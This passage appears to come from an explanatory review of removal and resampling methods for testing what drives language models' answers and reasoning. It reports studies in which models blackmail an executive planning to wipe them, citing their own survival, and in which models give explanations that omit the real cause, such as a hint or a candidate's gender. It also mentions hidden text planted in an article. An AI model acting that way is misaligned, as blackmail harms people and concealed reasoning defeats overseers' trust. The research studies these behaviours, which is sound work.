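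ContextCite's results support this for whole sentences. If prompts with half of their sentences missing made a model behave erratically, a simple weighted sum could not predict its scores so well. The predictions were worse when Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted single words, which depend more on one another. Basu and Chakraborty found that unknown-word and padding tokens disrupted GPT-2 far more than deletion did, which also fits. But these results don't rule out a constant shift, because the weighted sum would still predict well if every deletion lowered the answer's probability by the same amount.

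A shortened prompt can also read naturally but mean something different. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie, so the ablation removes a fact about Charlie and adds a false one about John.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that removal tests are unreliable for large language models. They write that altering a prompt can make a model refuse to answer, and that even a missing comma can change its output. A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text. For example, it may still name a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed.

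This last behaviour doesn't invalidate the test. If the model gives the same answer without those words, it didn't need them, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can count against an explanation that cites those words. Refusals are a more serious problem, because scoring the old answer conceals them. Suppose that deleting a document makes a model refuse nine times out of ten and otherwise answer as before. The old answer's probability falls to a tenth of its previous value, and its log-probability falls by 2.3. The document appears important, although the model didn't need it to answer. Generating a few new answers would reveal the refusals.

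How often this happens is unclear. Herrewijnen and colleagues wrote an opinion paper with no new measurements, and they cite a 2023 study for the refusals.

Removal can also show why a model refused a request. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to stop a model from summarising it. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a protester who set himself on fire. They count this as a miss, but the model refused to discuss that sentence even without the hidden text, so ContextCite may well have found the real cause.

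### Removing a step of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the input for later sentences, so researchers can test what a single step contributed. Deleting the step from finished reasoning is a poor test, for the same reason as with the year of birth. If a model writes that it will convert a number to decimal and then does so over the next ten sentences, deleting the first sentence leaves the result in place.

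*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore discards everything after the step being tested and compares two ways to continue. One forces the model to answer immediately, both before and after the step. The other, called *resampling*, lets the model write the rest of its reasoning again, 100 times with the step in place and 100 times from the point just before it.

In the runs from before the step, the model often writes the same thing again, so Bogdan and colleagues keep only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning. They convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and count two sentences as different if their embeddings are less similar than those of the median pair in the dataset. The importance of the step is the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in these runs and in the runs with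 the original sentence. If 80% of runs reach the right answer with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the others reach the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38.

Forced answers and resampling gave different results when used to test which sentences matter in the reasoning of a model with 14 billion parameters. The tests covered one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. Calculations were most important under forced answers, while sentences that state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step were most important under resampling.

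In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal, and from there it usually reached the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after this sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has chosen a method but not yet applied it.

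Resampling is a form of conditional replacement in which the model generates the replacement itself. The new sentence is always one that the model might have written at that point, so the test avoids unfamiliar text. But resampling takes a lot of computation. An average solution had 144 sentences, so testing each with 100 new continuations would require 14,400 continuations per solution.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a test that takes less compute than resampling. It blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures the change in later ones. They acknowledge that blocking attention gives the model unfamiliar input. The results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since the tests measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but it is too low for one test to replace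 the other.

### Sentences that return, and sentences that don't fit

With resampling, as with other forms of conditional replacement, the removed content can come back. A model that doesn't write "I should check this" at one point may write it two sentences later. To deal with this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample again wherever the content reappears. They call the number of rounds needed to remove it the sentence's *resilience*. They then measure the sentence's effect using only runs in which its content never returns.

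Macar and colleagues also tested inserting sentences that the model had not produced at that point in its reasoning. In one scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model, and some models blackmail him by threatening to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. These insertions hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar message that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

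Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning, because the model ignores or corrects text that doesn't fit. The immediate effects differed much less, with the model's own sentences changing its plan in the next few lines 67% of the time, against 62–65% for the others. The model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation. If so, their content would explain part of the difference, as well as their fit.

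### Did self-preservation cause the blackmail?

In the same scenario, models sometimes write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences reflect the motive for blackmail in four models. They used 20 examples per model of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 new continuations per sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds. Runs without them ended in nearly the same mix of outcomes, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome with two equally likely values, that is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had larger effects, but part of that difference comes from the method itself, since a run with no mention of a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end with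 a threat.

The result is good evidence that the models didn't need to state the motive. It is weaker evidence about whether the motive influenced them, because the prompt still included the news of the wipe in every run, and a model could respond to that without writing about its survival. Macar and colleagues also say that their result doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role. A more direct test would compare blackmail rates before and after editing the prompt, for example by removing the emails about the wipe.

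### Editing the prompt to find a hidden cause

Editing a prompt can expose a cause that a model's explanation leaves out. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose A 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders without changing their ages or skills, it chose A 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and age, but never gender.

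A difference of 44 points over 100 trials is too large to be chance, and the model favoured the woman both times. A paraphrase might also alter some answers, as Yang and colleagues found with medical questions, but there is no obvious reason it would cause a change like this one.

When a researcher edits a reasoning model's prompt, it matters whether they keep the old reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and let the model continue.

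The more of the model's old reasoning researchers kept after deleting a hint, the more often the model still chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. So if a researcher deletes a hint but keeps all the reasoning, the hint will appear to have little effect, because the reasoning was already shaped by it.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with a hint. The gradual rise alone doesn't prove their account, because any reasoning that ends in answer B would tend to lead a model towards B. Comparing the hinted reasoning with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint added.

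### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues use removal to change a model's decision instead of just measuring what influenced it. Their method, the *removal wrapper*, has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the pieces of information in the question, such as each candidate's age, gender and skills.
2. The model being explained gives an answer and an explanation, and the second model checks which pieces the explanation credits.
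3. The second model rewrites the question without the uncredited pieces.
4. The first model answers the rewritten question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

If the nursing explanation never mentions gender, the model has to answer again without information about anyone's gender. The method therefore makes the answer fit the explanation, whereas most attempts to improve faithfulness adjust the explanation instead.

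They tested it only on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer (100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B). For each piece of information, they measured how much changing it shifted the answers and how often the explanations credited it. The table shows the correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the explanations credited each piece in proportion to its influence.

| Model | Unmodified | Told to ignore the user's opinions | Removal wrapper |
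|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |

The wrapper also scored a perfect 1 on a test of how often explanations mention using a hint that changed the answer. This score was guaranteed, because the wrapper deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't mention. In another test, a separate model predicted the first model's answers to related questions. The original explanations made its predictions less accurate, while the wrapper's explanations made them more accurate, though the margins of error for the improvement extend to zero.

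The objection to unnatural inputs is weaker here than in a leave-one-out test. The model bases its decision on the shortened question, so its answer doesn't have to represent what happened on the full question. For the same reason, the new explanation doesn't account for the model's first answer.

The guarantee also depends on the second model finding every relevant piece of information and removing all traces of it. Deleting "woman" is not enough if a first name or a pronoun remains. The new explanation must also cite the same pieces of information as the old one, or a hidden influence can return. If an explanation omits something that should count, such as a nursing qualification, the wrapper deletes that information and the model decides without it. The hints were an easy case in this respect because they pointed to randomly chosen answers, so the model lost nothing useful when they were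 removed.
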